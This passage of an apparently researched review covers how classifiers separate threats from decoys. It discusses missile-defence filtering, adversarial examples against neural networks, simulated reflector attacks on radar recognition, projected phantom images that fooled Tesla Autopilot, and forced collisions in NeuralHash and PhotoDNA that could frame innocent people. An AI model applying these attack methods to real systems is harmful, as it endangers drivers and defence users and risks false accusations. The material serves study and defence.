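| Both sensors on all eleven objects | 3% |

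The combination roughly halves the leakage of either sensor alone, but the warhead is still about nine times as likely to get through as it would be if the precise sensor had time to measure everything. Of the 27 percentage points of leakage, about 25 come from warheads that the crude filter rejects as decoys before the precise sensor measures them. A better precise sensor could remove only the other two. For the same reason, Weiner and Rocklin find that when the precise sensor has limited capacity, the crude filter must reach some minimum quality for the defence to meet its leakage target.

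An attacker therefore has good reason to disguise a warhead against the crude filter, even if the disguise would fail under a precise measurement. Adding decoys also helps the attacker, because the precise sensor could measure 27 per cent of the objects with ten decoys but only 3 per cent with a hundred. Extra interceptors can again compensate, at a high cost. The filter matters most when interceptors are few, since a defence with plenty of them shoots mostly at decoys with or without it.

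### Deciding from part of a track

A recent classifier for fighter aircraft shows how much a system can learn from a few seconds of data when nobody is trying to deceive it. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) sort aircraft and missiles into eight types, including bombers, airliners, fighters and small drones. They had no public data, so they simulated 500 20-second tracks of each type and cut them into one-second pieces. For each piece, three learned classifiers estimate the type from the object's motion, altitude and radar reflection. The system combines these estimates with one another and with those from earlier pieces.

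Individually, the three classifiers identified the type correctly in 74 to 81 per cent of pieces. The full system reached 88 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a standard method of combining evidence. From the first second, it correctly and consistently classified over 95 per cent of missile and small drone tracks and more than 75 per cent of bomber tracks. Computing each answer took about a hundredth of a second, so the delay comes from waiting for data.

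These figures are somewhat inflated because Bhutia and colleagues count an answer such as "either bomber or airliner" or "either military or civilian helicopter" as correct if the true type is one of the two. A pilot deciding whether to shoot needs to know which of the two it is, although they reasonably argue that an uncertain answer is better for the pilot than a wrong one. The simulation is also simple. Its bombers and airliners both fly at 75 to 105 metres per second, roughly an airliner's take-off or landing speed.

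A second part of the system predicts whether the target is hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. It is right 93 per cent of the time, but a simple decision tree using one second of data at a time did equally well. When Bhutia and colleagues combined the tree's answers over time by the standard method, accuracy fell to 85 per cent, because a target's behaviour can change during a track and the method kept counting early evidence that no longer applied. They brought accuracy back to 93 per cent by discarding the accumulated evidence whenever a new piece conflicted with it strongly enough.

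Bhutia and colleagues state that their method assumes a single target and doesn't explicitly model deceptive behaviour, which they call common in real combat. When they added random noise, the accuracy of type classification fell from 87 per cent to 73 per cent at the highest level of one kind of noise. But random noise doesn't show what would happen if an opponent chose the most misleading behaviour. For example, a bomber crew could fly like an airliner during the seconds when the system forms its first estimate. The type classifier has no rule for discarding old evidence, so that estimate might persist, though nobody has tested this.

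### When is waiting worth its cost?

Another look is worthwhile if it is expected to reduce the cost of errors by more than the delay costs. Achenchabe and colleagues' formula, which adds the cost of a wrong answer to the cost of the time taken, expresses this trade-off. Suppose that threats and decoys are equally common, that both errors are equally harmful and that each look costs 1 per cent as much as an error. For a test that fixes the number of looks in advance, the best choices are:

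| Separation per look | Best number of looks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 38% |

As decoys improve, the defence should wait longer at first, then less. Against very good decoys, each look adds so little information that the time is better spent elsewhere. A rule to keep looking until sure would instead spend the most time on the objects where each look adds the least.

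The penalty for taking another sensor reading usually changes over time. A car travelling at 120 km/h gets 33 metres closer to an obstacle every second, so the longer it waits to brake, the harder it must brake. A missile defence system with one chance to fire loses almost nothing by waiting until that chance is about to pass, but if it waits any longer, it cannot intercept the missile.

Waiting can help even if the sensor measures each object only once, because the defence can compare objects before it fires. Weiner and Rocklin consider an attack of two warheads and four decoys against two interceptors. With a separation of 3, their formulas give about a 10 per cent chance that at least one warhead gets through if the defence sees all six objects before firing. The chance rises to about 27 per cent if the defence must decide on each object as it arrives, using one threshold throughout.

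But the longer the defence spends looking, the less time it has for a second shot. Weiner and Rocklin recommend firing several interceptors at once when time is short and interceptors are plentiful. When interceptors are scarce and there is time, they prefer to fire one, check whether it worked and fire again only if necessary. With Wilkening's 70 per cent chance of success per shot, firing up to four in turn works as well as firing four together but uses only 1.4 interceptors on average, if the checks are reliable and the defence starts early enough.

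## How are learned classifiers fooled?

The classifiers described so far compare an object's score with distributions that an engineer wrote down. Many modern image and radar classifiers are instead neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. Nobody specifies which properties of an image the network should use, so it comes to depend on any that predict the label, including some that an attacker can easily change.

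### What counts as an adversarial example

The usual formal definition covers only small changes to an input that the classifier already gets right. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer to an input x, and O(x) for the true class, so that f(x) = O(x) at the start. As Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) put it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, an altered input x* is a "sensitivity" adversarial example if

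f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The definition assumes that such a small change leaves the true class unchanged. For images, the distance may be the largest change to any one pixel, the number of pixels changed, or the total change across all pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and no pixel may change by more than 8 steps, then ε = 8/255.

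Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right when an attacker can make any change within the limit. If a network has 99 per cent ordinary accuracy and 60 per cent robust accuracy, an attacker can make it misclassify 39 more inputs in every hundred.

### Why a small change can be enough

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that small changes fool networks because networks learn features that are predictive but brittle. A feature is any number g(x) that a network could compute from an input x. Let y be +1 for a threat and −1 for a harmless object, and scale the feature so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × g(x) is above zero, because it then tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted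 change to every input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor robust features over brittle ones.

A classifier that combines many weak features can be accurate but easy to fool. Suppose a network averages 10,000 pixels, each brighter in images of threats by 0.03 standard deviations. If the noise in each pixel is independent, the average has a separation of √10,000 × 0.03 = 3, as good as the better classifiers in the missile examples. An attacker who darkens every pixel by 0.03 standard deviations removes that separation, so threats score like harmless objects. Randomly brightening or darkening each pixel by the same amount would typically move the score only about a hundredth as much, because the changes would mostly cancel. A network can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail against a small deliberate change.

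Ilyas and colleagues tested whether brittle features carry information. For each training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they picked a new class at random. They altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

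The small changes might also have added faint features that people associate with the new class. A stricter version of the experiment addressed this by choosing the new class according to a fixed rule, so that everything a person could see in the picture consistently suggested a wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7 per cent accuracy, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

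Brittle features help explain why an attack designed against one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network. Keeping a classifier secret is therefore only a partial defence, because an attacker may be able to train a substitute and design an attack on it that also fools the original.

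Some attacks change real but brittle features of the data, while others exploit blind spots peculiar to one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by comparing each attacked network with four others of the same design, trained from different random starting points. An attack had probably changed a feature if the other four also shifted towards the wrong answer, and had found a blind spot if they didn't. Under tight limits on the size of the change, a substantial share of successful attacks used blind spots, and under looser limits most used features.

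The two kinds also differed in how well they survived slight changes to the picture. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95 per cent of the time, while those built to fool only one network returned to the true label 86 per cent of the time. A second look from a slightly different position might also undo an attack on a blind spot, but it would probably do little against an attack on a feature.

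Crawford and colleagues also cast doubt on an easy remedy, which is to filter the brittle features out of the training pictures. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on filtered pictures gave a reasonably robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly on attacked pictures. They found that the filtered pictures still contained brittle features.

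### When the object changes and the answer doesn't

A classifier can also fail by ignoring a change that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activity, both for handwritten digits and for photographs. They attributed this partly to the standard training objective. Tramèr and colleagues define such an "invariance" adversarial example, again starting from an input that the classifier gets right, by

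f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,

with the condition that x* must still belong to some recognisable class.

Making a network resist small changes can cause it to miss a change in what a picture shows, because distance in pixels is a poor guide to content. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. When they instead added random noise to the original, with the same total change in pixel values, the bird was still plainly a goldfinch. A network that gives the same answer to every picture within that distance of the original will call the pineapple a goldfinch. If the designer reduces the distance to exclude the pineapple, harmless changes just beyond it may again fool the network.

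A better measure of distance between pictures would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a measure always put a picture closer to every picture of its own class than to any picture of another class, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled one.

### The trade-off in handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues measured the trade-off on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which networks could resist large changes. They tried to turn one digit into another while staying within the limits that robust networks were built to withstand. Software altered 100 digits under each limit, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70 per cent of the people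 chose the same new digit.

The software succeeded with 21 per cent of digits when it could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the limit was 0.4, it succeeded with 37 per cent, while alterations by hand succeeded 88 per cent of the time. When the software could change a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded with 55 per cent and typically needed about 25 pixels.

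They then asked how often each network agreed with people about the digits whose class had changed:

| Network | Unaltered digits | Few pixels changed | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust design | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Trained on attacks of up to 0.3 | 99% | 56% | 0% | 16% |

All three networks were equally good at reading normal digits, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. Binary-ABS had a published robust accuracy of 60 per cent at the 0.4 limit, but it agreed with people on only 8 per cent of the digits that had changed class within that limit. (The scores are lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because an alteration that changes the class with less distortion is less likely to change the network's answer.)

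Another network failed in the same way despite a proof that it would keep the correct original answer for at least 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel. On all 100 digits altered by software at that limit, including those that people still read as before, it gave the original answer 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The proof was correct, but it assumed the original label was still right even after the digit had become a different one.

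A change of 0.4 in every pixel is very large, and a cautious designer could choose a lower limit, but that would only reduce the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to withstand progressively larger changes and found that the networks agreed with people less often as the limit rose. Even networks trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

They trace the failure to gaps in the training data. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so a crude property such as the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even with a lot of noise. A network can score well by using such a property, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data brought the robust networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

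Some of the percentages rest on only a few dozen digits, and handwritten digits are much simpler than radar or camera images. The trade-off may be less rigid than the title of the 2020 paper suggests. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a network trained on examples of both failures at the same time is relatively robust to both. It also reports that the earlier software often could not reliably label its own altered digits, so people had to label them.

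A later experiment nevertheless points the same way. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make small changes to pictures that altered their true class. Robust networks did very poorly on the altered pictures. They were also less confident and less accurate on ordinary training pictures that lay close to a picture of another class. Yeats and colleagues conclude that brittle and meaningful features overlap considerably, so a network that learns to ignore brittle features will also lose some meaningful ones.

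### Why a good decoy is a problem of invariance

If x is a real tank and x* is an inflatable one, the true class changes from threat to harmless, the sensor readings change very little, and the classifier still labels the object a tank, so x* is an invariance example. A warhead hidden in a balloon is also an invariance example, with an empty balloon as x, because the balloon becomes a threat and the classifier still labels it harmless. If someone adds a small pattern to a real tank and the classifier stops recognising it, the result is a sensitivity example.

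Robust accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier rejects decoys. A classifier scores well by keeping its answer when the input changes slightly, but to reject a good decoy it must change its answer because of a slight difference. If a tank and its copy differ mainly in a faint detail of the radar return, training the network to ignore faint details could remove the evidence it needs to tell them apart.

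In Weiner and Rocklin's bell-curve model, a defence that compensates for disguised threats can become much easier to fool with decoys. The defence in the earlier example has a separation of 3, leakage of 10 per cent and false alarms on about 4 per cent of decoys. Suppose an attacker learns to lower the score of every threat by one standard deviation. To keep leakage at 10 per cent, the defence must lower its threshold by the same amount, and it then mistakes about 24 per cent of decoys for threats, more than five times as many as before.

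A good enough decoy leaves no evidence in the readings that it is a decoy, so better training can't help. This differs from the digit example, where people could see that a 3 had become a 5, so the picture contained evidence that a better network could have used.

### Attacks on radar target recognition

Radar target recognition is one area where this research is still far from a field test. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected as an aircraft or satellite moves. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that people find these pictures hard to read. Users therefore tend to rely on software, and an attacker has less need to make changes unnoticeable.

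Attacks on classifiers of radar images fall into three groups. In a digital attack, the researcher edits the image after the radar has produced it, which in practice would require access to the defender's data. In a simulated physical attack, the researcher calculates how an object placed in the scene would change the image. In a physical test, a real radar observes a real object.

SAIPAS is a simulated physical attack. Lemeire and colleagues calculated the echoes from small metal reflectors on or near a vehicle and added them to pictures from MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s that covers ten types of vehicle. Their five networks classified the unaltered pictures with 98.8 to 99.7 per cent accuracy. Earlier simulations had assumed that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would look. SAIPAS drops this assumption but still gives the attacker full knowledge of the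 network and the radar's specifications. The main results, all against one network designed for radar pictures, were:

| Simulated attack | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, random positions | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors, optimised, viewing direction unknown | 40.7% |
| Four reflectors, optimised, viewing direction unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors, optimised, viewing direction unknown | 82.2% |
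| One reflector, optimised, viewing direction known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One reflector, optimised, viewing direction known exactly | 99.2% |

The gap between 7.4 and 69.1 per cent shows that the attack exploits what the network has learned, since bright spots in random places did little. It also suggests that an attacker who has to guess at the network could lose much of the benefit. When Lemeire and colleagues designed the attack on one network and tried it on another, the result depended heavily on the pair. In one pair, the second network misclassified 76.9 per cent of pictures, but most of the networks were poor substitutes for the one under attack.

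The 99.2 per cent figure is the least informative, because Lemeire and colleagues tested each attack on the same picture they had used to design it. The 69.1 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation, because it counts any wrong vehicle type as a success. Eight of the ten types in MSTAR are combat vehicles. If the network mistakes a T-72 tank for a T-62, the attack counts as a success, but a weapon that targets tanks would still strike.

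An average over viewing directions also doesn't show how errors combine when the radar takes several pictures. Suppose it takes three from different directions, and each has an independent 69 per cent chance of being misclassified. At least two would be wrong about 77 per cent of the time, so a majority vote could be less accurate than a single picture. All three would be wrong only 33 per cent of the time. A defence that acts when it recognises a threat in any one of the pictures would therefore usually catch the disguised vehicle, but a decoy would also need to fool it only once in three pictures.

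Purely digital attacks on the same collection also succeed often. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) slightly distorted the shapes in MSTAR pictures, mostly in the background. Across eight networks, the attack caused errors on an average of 78.6 per cent of the pictures that each network had previously classified correctly. Training one network on attacked pictures reduced the success rate against it from 81.7 to 63.0 per cent. A much simpler existing attack averaged 69.8 per cent across the eight networks, so they were already fragile.

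The data may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues found that the networks relied more on the background than on the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues report that all the MSTAR pictures of one vehicle type show the same scene from different directions. A network may therefore learn to recognise the ground as well as the tank. If so, near-perfect accuracy on MSTAR is weak evidence that a network would recognise the same tank in another field. Fooling such a network is also weak evidence about how easily one trained on more varied scenes could be fooled.

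Three of the same researchers, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), attacked software that finds ships in radar images in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*. They digitally weakened the signal in a patch at each ship's known position. On 100 test images, the share of ships missed rose from 4.0 to 41.3 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image. A defender could not correct both errors by moving the detection threshold. Despite the words "physically realizable" in the title, the experiment used no radar. Radio jamming might have a similar effect, but the researchers did not generate or test a jamming signal. Their comparison with older patches also favours the new one, because they placed the older patches at random.

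### From simulation to the field

Papers on radar recognition often call an attack "physical" when it exists only in simulation. In the October 2026 revision of SAIPAS, Lemeire and colleagues still state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on these radar systems, and that the literature contains no validated end-to-end test with a radar in flight. The statement is recent enough that it probably still holds for published work, but it doesn't rule out secret military tests.

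The simulations leave out effects that could weaken an attack. SAIPAS adds the reflectors' echoes to the original picture as if the vehicle and the reflectors did not affect each other, but radar waves can bounce between them, and the hull can hide a reflector from the radar. Rough surfaces, clutter and deviations from the planned flight path would also alter the picture. Reflectors placed at the calculated positions might obstruct a hatch or a sensor. The positions also suit only one arrangement of vehicle and background, so the crew might have to adjust the reflectors whenever the vehicle moved. Zhang, Qin and colleagues say their own distortions are hard to produce physically.

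Attacks designed on a computer are easier to use in the field against cameras, because a printed pattern is enough. Infrared attacks need a pattern of warm and cool areas, which weather or a running engine can change. Both depend heavily on distance and angle. A patch that covers 100 by 100 pixels at 50 metres covers only 25 by 25 at 200 metres, one-sixteenth as many, and if it turns 60 degrees away from the camera it appears half as wide. A high success rate in close, head-on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will fool a drone that first sees the vehicle from far away and above. A pattern meant to hide the vehicle must keep working as the drone approaches, while a decoy may need to fool the classifier only until the weapon has committed to its target.

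## Can an attacker provoke the system into acting wrongly?

Many of the attacks described so far hide a threat from the classifier. An attacker may instead want the system to act. If the action does harm by itself, or uses up something scarce such as interceptors, the attacker needs only a harmless object that the classifier mislabels as a threat.

The cost-ratio rule can make such attacks easier because it often favours acting on weak evidence, which takes little effort to fake. The rule also uses the average harm of a false alarm, whereas an attacker can choose the moment when a false alarm does the most harm. Suppose the rule justifies braking at a 0.8 per cent chance of an obstacle, as in the earlier example. If an attacker triggers the brakes only when a lorry is close behind, making a false alarm ten times as harmful, the car should wait until the probability reaches about 7.5 per cent.

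### Phantom pedestrians and road signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X's Autopilot and the Mobileye 630 (a camera unit that warns the driver). They showed both systems "phantoms", which are flat images of solid objects. When they projected a pedestrian onto the road, the Tesla braked. When they added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard, the car stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye unit gave false notifications about road signs. The January 2020 preprint also lists steering into the oncoming lane among the reactions.

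The images could be very brief. In their summary, Nassi and colleagues report that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) instead reports that it took 420 milliseconds to reliably fool the Tesla and 125 milliseconds to fool the Mobileye. A driver could easily miss a sign shown for either length of time.

The attack required equipment worth a few hundred dollars and no knowledge of the software. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car treats a projection as real even if its radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing. But in Achenchabe and colleagues' example, the radar reading overrode the camera's and the car released its brakes. Nassi and colleagues don't regard phantoms as a software bug, because the detectors had never learned to tell real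 objects from fake ones. They built an extra check from four small neural networks, which assess an object's light, context, surface and depth from the camera picture alone. In their tests, it misclassified at most 0.6 per cent of either phantoms or real objects.

They told both companies of the problem, but researchers have kept finding versions of it. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hid the phantom signs in printed advertisements in a form human drivers wouldn't notice. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes a test where a projector casts false lane lines onto a track in front of a test vehicle. *Ghost Attack* (2026) extends the idea to face recognition, which can also mistake a flat image for a solid object.

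*PHANTOM* (2025) used images that look solid only from a certain angle. In a driving simulator, the attack succeeded every time in sunny and cloudy conditions once the car was within 7 to 8 metres. In the evening and at night, it succeeded 50 to 100 per cent of the time, at 4 to 7 metres. At 50 mph, the top speed in the simulation, a car covers eight metres in just over a third of a second, so it would have very little time to react to the illusion. Tests in simulators and on experimental vehicles don't show whether a current production car would still brake for a phantom.

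### Harmless pictures that match a list of illegal ones

Many online services look for known images of child sexual abuse by comparing each picture's perceptual hash, a short code computed from the picture, with a list. Resizing or compressing a picture should change its hash little or not at all. Two unrelated pictures with the same hash form a collision, and a harmless picture that collides with a listed one is a decoy.

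In 2021, Apple announced that it would check photographs on users' own devices before they reached iCloud, using a function called NeuralHash. A neural network reduces each picture to 128 numbers, and a second step turns these into a 96-bit hash. Within weeks, according to the blog Educated Guesswork, someone under the name Asuhariet Ygvar had extracted the function from Apple's software, and Cory Cornelius had used it to construct a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash. The blog's author found this unsurprising and thought it mattered little for Apple's plan.

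Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how often such attacks work. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures as a stand-in for the list and tried to alter 10,000 other photographs so that each matched an entry. They succeeded with 90.8 per cent, usually with changes that were hard to see. They targeted the closest entry for each photograph, so forcing a match with a particular entry would probably be harder.

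Struppek and colleagues warned that an attacker could frame innocent people by sending them harmless pictures altered to cause a match, or flood the system with false alarms. Apple's design offered some protection against framing. It required several matches before anyone could decrypt and review the pictures, and a reviewer would then see that they were harmless. Review helps less against flooding, because the attacker wants to use up the reviewers' time. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year, but such an estimate is of little use when someone has altered pictures to cause a match.

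Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for an undisclosed purpose. They also found collisions between unaltered photographs of different faces after computing only about 65,000 hashes. Finding a collision would take about 280 trillion hashes if they were evenly spread. Apple reproduced all their results and told them it was looking for solutions.

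These accidental collisions are less alarming than the first number makes them seem. A set of 65,000 pictures contains about two billion pairs, and a collision in any pair counts, whereas a false accusation requires a match with the list. The collisions are also not quite as new as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel claim, because *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) credits two 2021 sources with finding natural collisions among public images.

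The same weakness affects PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash function that more than 150 organisations use. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) derived a mathematical description that reproduced its output on a large set of test images. They used it to make harmless pictures match chosen hashes, and to change a picture's hash enough to avoid a match. Both attacks succeeded close to 100 per cent of the time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version in use. The European Commission had cited a false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that figure to a 2019 report in which PhotoDNA's creator gave it without explaining how he arrived at it.

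An attacker may not need to know how the hash function works. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that uses only the hashes. On 30 pairs of images and four functions, including NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, the search forced matches about as often as earlier methods, or more often, and needed far fewer queries.

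*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* found that PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and a third function, PDQ, were significantly robust to attempts to avoid a match or to reconstruct a picture from its hash. It didn't test forced matches, so it doesn't contradict the evidence on them.

### Making a network filter block its own users

In the early 2000s, researchers designed systems to stop new computer worms faster than human analysts could. These systems extracted a pattern, called a signature, from suspicious traffic and blocked any later traffic that contained it. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed that an attacker could manipulate such a system into generating signatures that match legitimate traffic. The system then denies service to the users it is supposed to protect. They named this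 an allergy attack, after the immune system's reaction to harmless substances.

*Paper 4*, a 2007 blog post with notes on the work, suggests why the attack succeeds. Many of the systems used one method to detect an attack and another to create the signature, which was often the longest run of bytes shared by the suspicious messages. Traffic could therefore look suspicious for one reason and yield a signature based on something else, such as a phrase that also appears in ordinary requests.

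One mistake here can create a rule that blocks every later user whose traffic contains the pattern, whereas a phantom has to fool each car separately. An operator who notices can delete the rule but can't restore the connections it has already blocked. A perceptual hash list could fail in a similar way. Struppek and colleagues point out that a government or service provider could add hashes of political images to the list, and the system would flag people who had those images.

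In a later paper, Chung and Mok argue that comparing each new signature with a sample of normal traffic, and discarding it if it matches, doesn't work if normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice. They present two attacks that this check can't stop. One gap is that a recorded sample can't contain web pages published after the recording was made. They also propose measuring the damage with a version of PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. Blocking a page that most visitors pass through can do more harm than blocking many obscure ones. Both papers are nearly two decades old, so they don't show how well current products would resist these attacks.

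### Wasting a jammer's power

Attackers can also use false positives to exhaust a system. *Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming* (Costa and Sagduyu, 2024) models a case in which the deception protects a radio link. A jammer with limited average power uses a neural network to detect transmissions, then broadcasts interference to disrupt them. A second transmitter sends meaningless decoy signals whenever the real transmitter is silent. The jammer can't distinguish the decoys from real transmissions, so it uses power on both.

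Suppose the jammer has an average of 1 unit of power per time slot and detects every transmission perfectly. If real messages occupy 60 per cent of the slots and the rest are empty, it can use 1.67 units on each message. If decoys fill the remaining slots, it has to jam every slot and can use only 1 unit on each, 40 per cent less.

Costa and Sagduyu report a much smaller drop, about 4 per cent for the same traffic and more than 7 per cent when real messages are rarer. Detection errors could explain part of the difference, because a jammer that already attacks empty slots has less power left to waste. But the simple calculation gives a 4 per cent drop only if the jammer attacks empty slots nine-tenths as often as busy ones. The paper gives transmission power in a logarithmic unit, and if its percentages refer to that unit, the real reduction in power would be larger.

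Costa and Sagduyu also measure how old the receiver's latest information becomes before the next update arrives. Decoys reduce this peak age by more than 8 per cent in the main case and by more than 11 per cent when real messages fill a fifth of the slots. The numerical model behind these results favours the defence, because the decoy signal reaches the jammer at twice the strength of the real one. They acknowledge that the defence might need more convincing decoys against a jammer trained to recognise them.

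Decoys can also weaken the jammer more easily than they can stop it, because its power budget is an average over time and it can respond by attacking every slot with less power. A missile defence, by contrast, can't launch part of an interceptor, and once it has fired its whole stock, it can't fire again until someone reloads it.

### Is it easier to fake a signal or to hide one?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise this question about weapons that do not yet exist. They consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Another is a mechanism that automatically disables important US assets if it detects that the United States has struck first. An enemy would have to hide a real attack from the shield to defeat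 it, and would have to fake evidence of an American attack to misuse the disabling mechanism.

Patell and Guest suggest that whether an attacker would find it easier to fake a signal or block a real one depends on the kind of signal. If the system relies on authenticated messages, which carry cryptographic proof of who sent them, blocking a real message may be easier than forging one. If it relies on physical sensors such as radar or seismometers, creating a false signal may be easier than suppressing every trace of a real event. They don't test this argument.

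The phantom experiments fit the argument about physical sensors, since a projector was enough to make the cars detect a pedestrian who wasn't there. But Nassi and colleagues didn't try to hide a real pedestrian from the same cars, so their results can't show which is easier. The jammer model also loosely fits, because a decoy transmitter only has to send a signal, while a real transmitter that hides by using less power also makes its message harder to receive.

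In the hash experiments, Struppek and colleagues tested both attacks on one system and found it easier to hide a picture than to force a false match. Forcing a match took an average of about 1,190 steps and succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time, while changing a picture's hash took about five steps and always succeeded. All 96 bits must be right to force a match, so changing a single bit is enough to avoid an exact one. Hiding still succeeded every time when they required half of the bits to differ, but it took more steps.

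Patell and Guest's distinction doesn't explain this result, because NeuralHash neither authenticates pictures nor senses anything physical beyond what a camera has already recorded. The number of inputs that count as a threat may matter more. A pedestrian detector must recognize people of every shape, in any clothes and any light, which gives a forger many ways to succeed. A hash filter accepts only close matches to listed pictures. Message authentication is stricter still, because the forger must produce the right code without knowing the secret key. But accepting few inputs gives little protection once an attacker can calculate one that will be accepted, as shown by the attacks on PhotoDNA, which succeeded almost every time in both directions.

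The way a system combines its sensors can also change whether it is easier to fake a threat or to hide one. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of making each of two sensors report a false threat, and the same chance of making each miss a real one, with the sensors failing independently. If the system acts when either sensor reports a threat, faking a threat works 51 per cent of the time and hiding one works 9 per cent of the time. If it acts only when both report a threat, faking works 9 per cent of the time and hiding works 51 per cent.

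Authentication doesn't always prevent an attacker from provoking a wrong action. Jamming hides an attack only if the system treats silence as safe. If the system instead expects a regular authenticated message that all is well, and acts when the message stops, an attacker can cause a false alarm by jamming the message, without forging anything. Authentication also proves only where a message came from, so a camera can correctly sign a report of a pedestrian that is really a projection.

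The owner of an active shield might also try to deceive it. Patell and Guest note that a country could fake an attack on itself to unlock its own weapons, and that each side in a negotiation would favour criteria it secretly knew how to fool. They think a simpler restriction, such as preventing a weapon from working outside a set area, might be easier to protect because the system would only need to determine its location.

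## How have decoys fared against real defences?

Engineers have tested missile defences against decoys since the 1960s, but they chose easily recognised decoys for the main US tests. In Ukraine and Iran, defences have faced decoys that their opponents chose, but governments have published very little about how often those decoys worked.

### Why a balloon keeps pace with a warhead

A light decoy keeps pace with a warhead in space because gravity accelerates both equally, whatever their mass. Air treats them differently, because it slows an object by

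deceleration = ρ v² C A / (2m),

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the object's speed, C is a number that depends on its shape, A is its frontal area and m is its mass. A balloon with the size and shape of a warhead but a five-hundredth of its mass slows 500 times as fast. Above about 100 kilometres, ρ is close to zero, so the difference appears only in the last minute of flight.

Small pushes at release spread the objects out. A balloon that leaves the missile one metre per second faster than the warhead is more than a kilometre away from it after 20 minutes. Radar can measure this gap, but the gap doesn't show which object is heavier.

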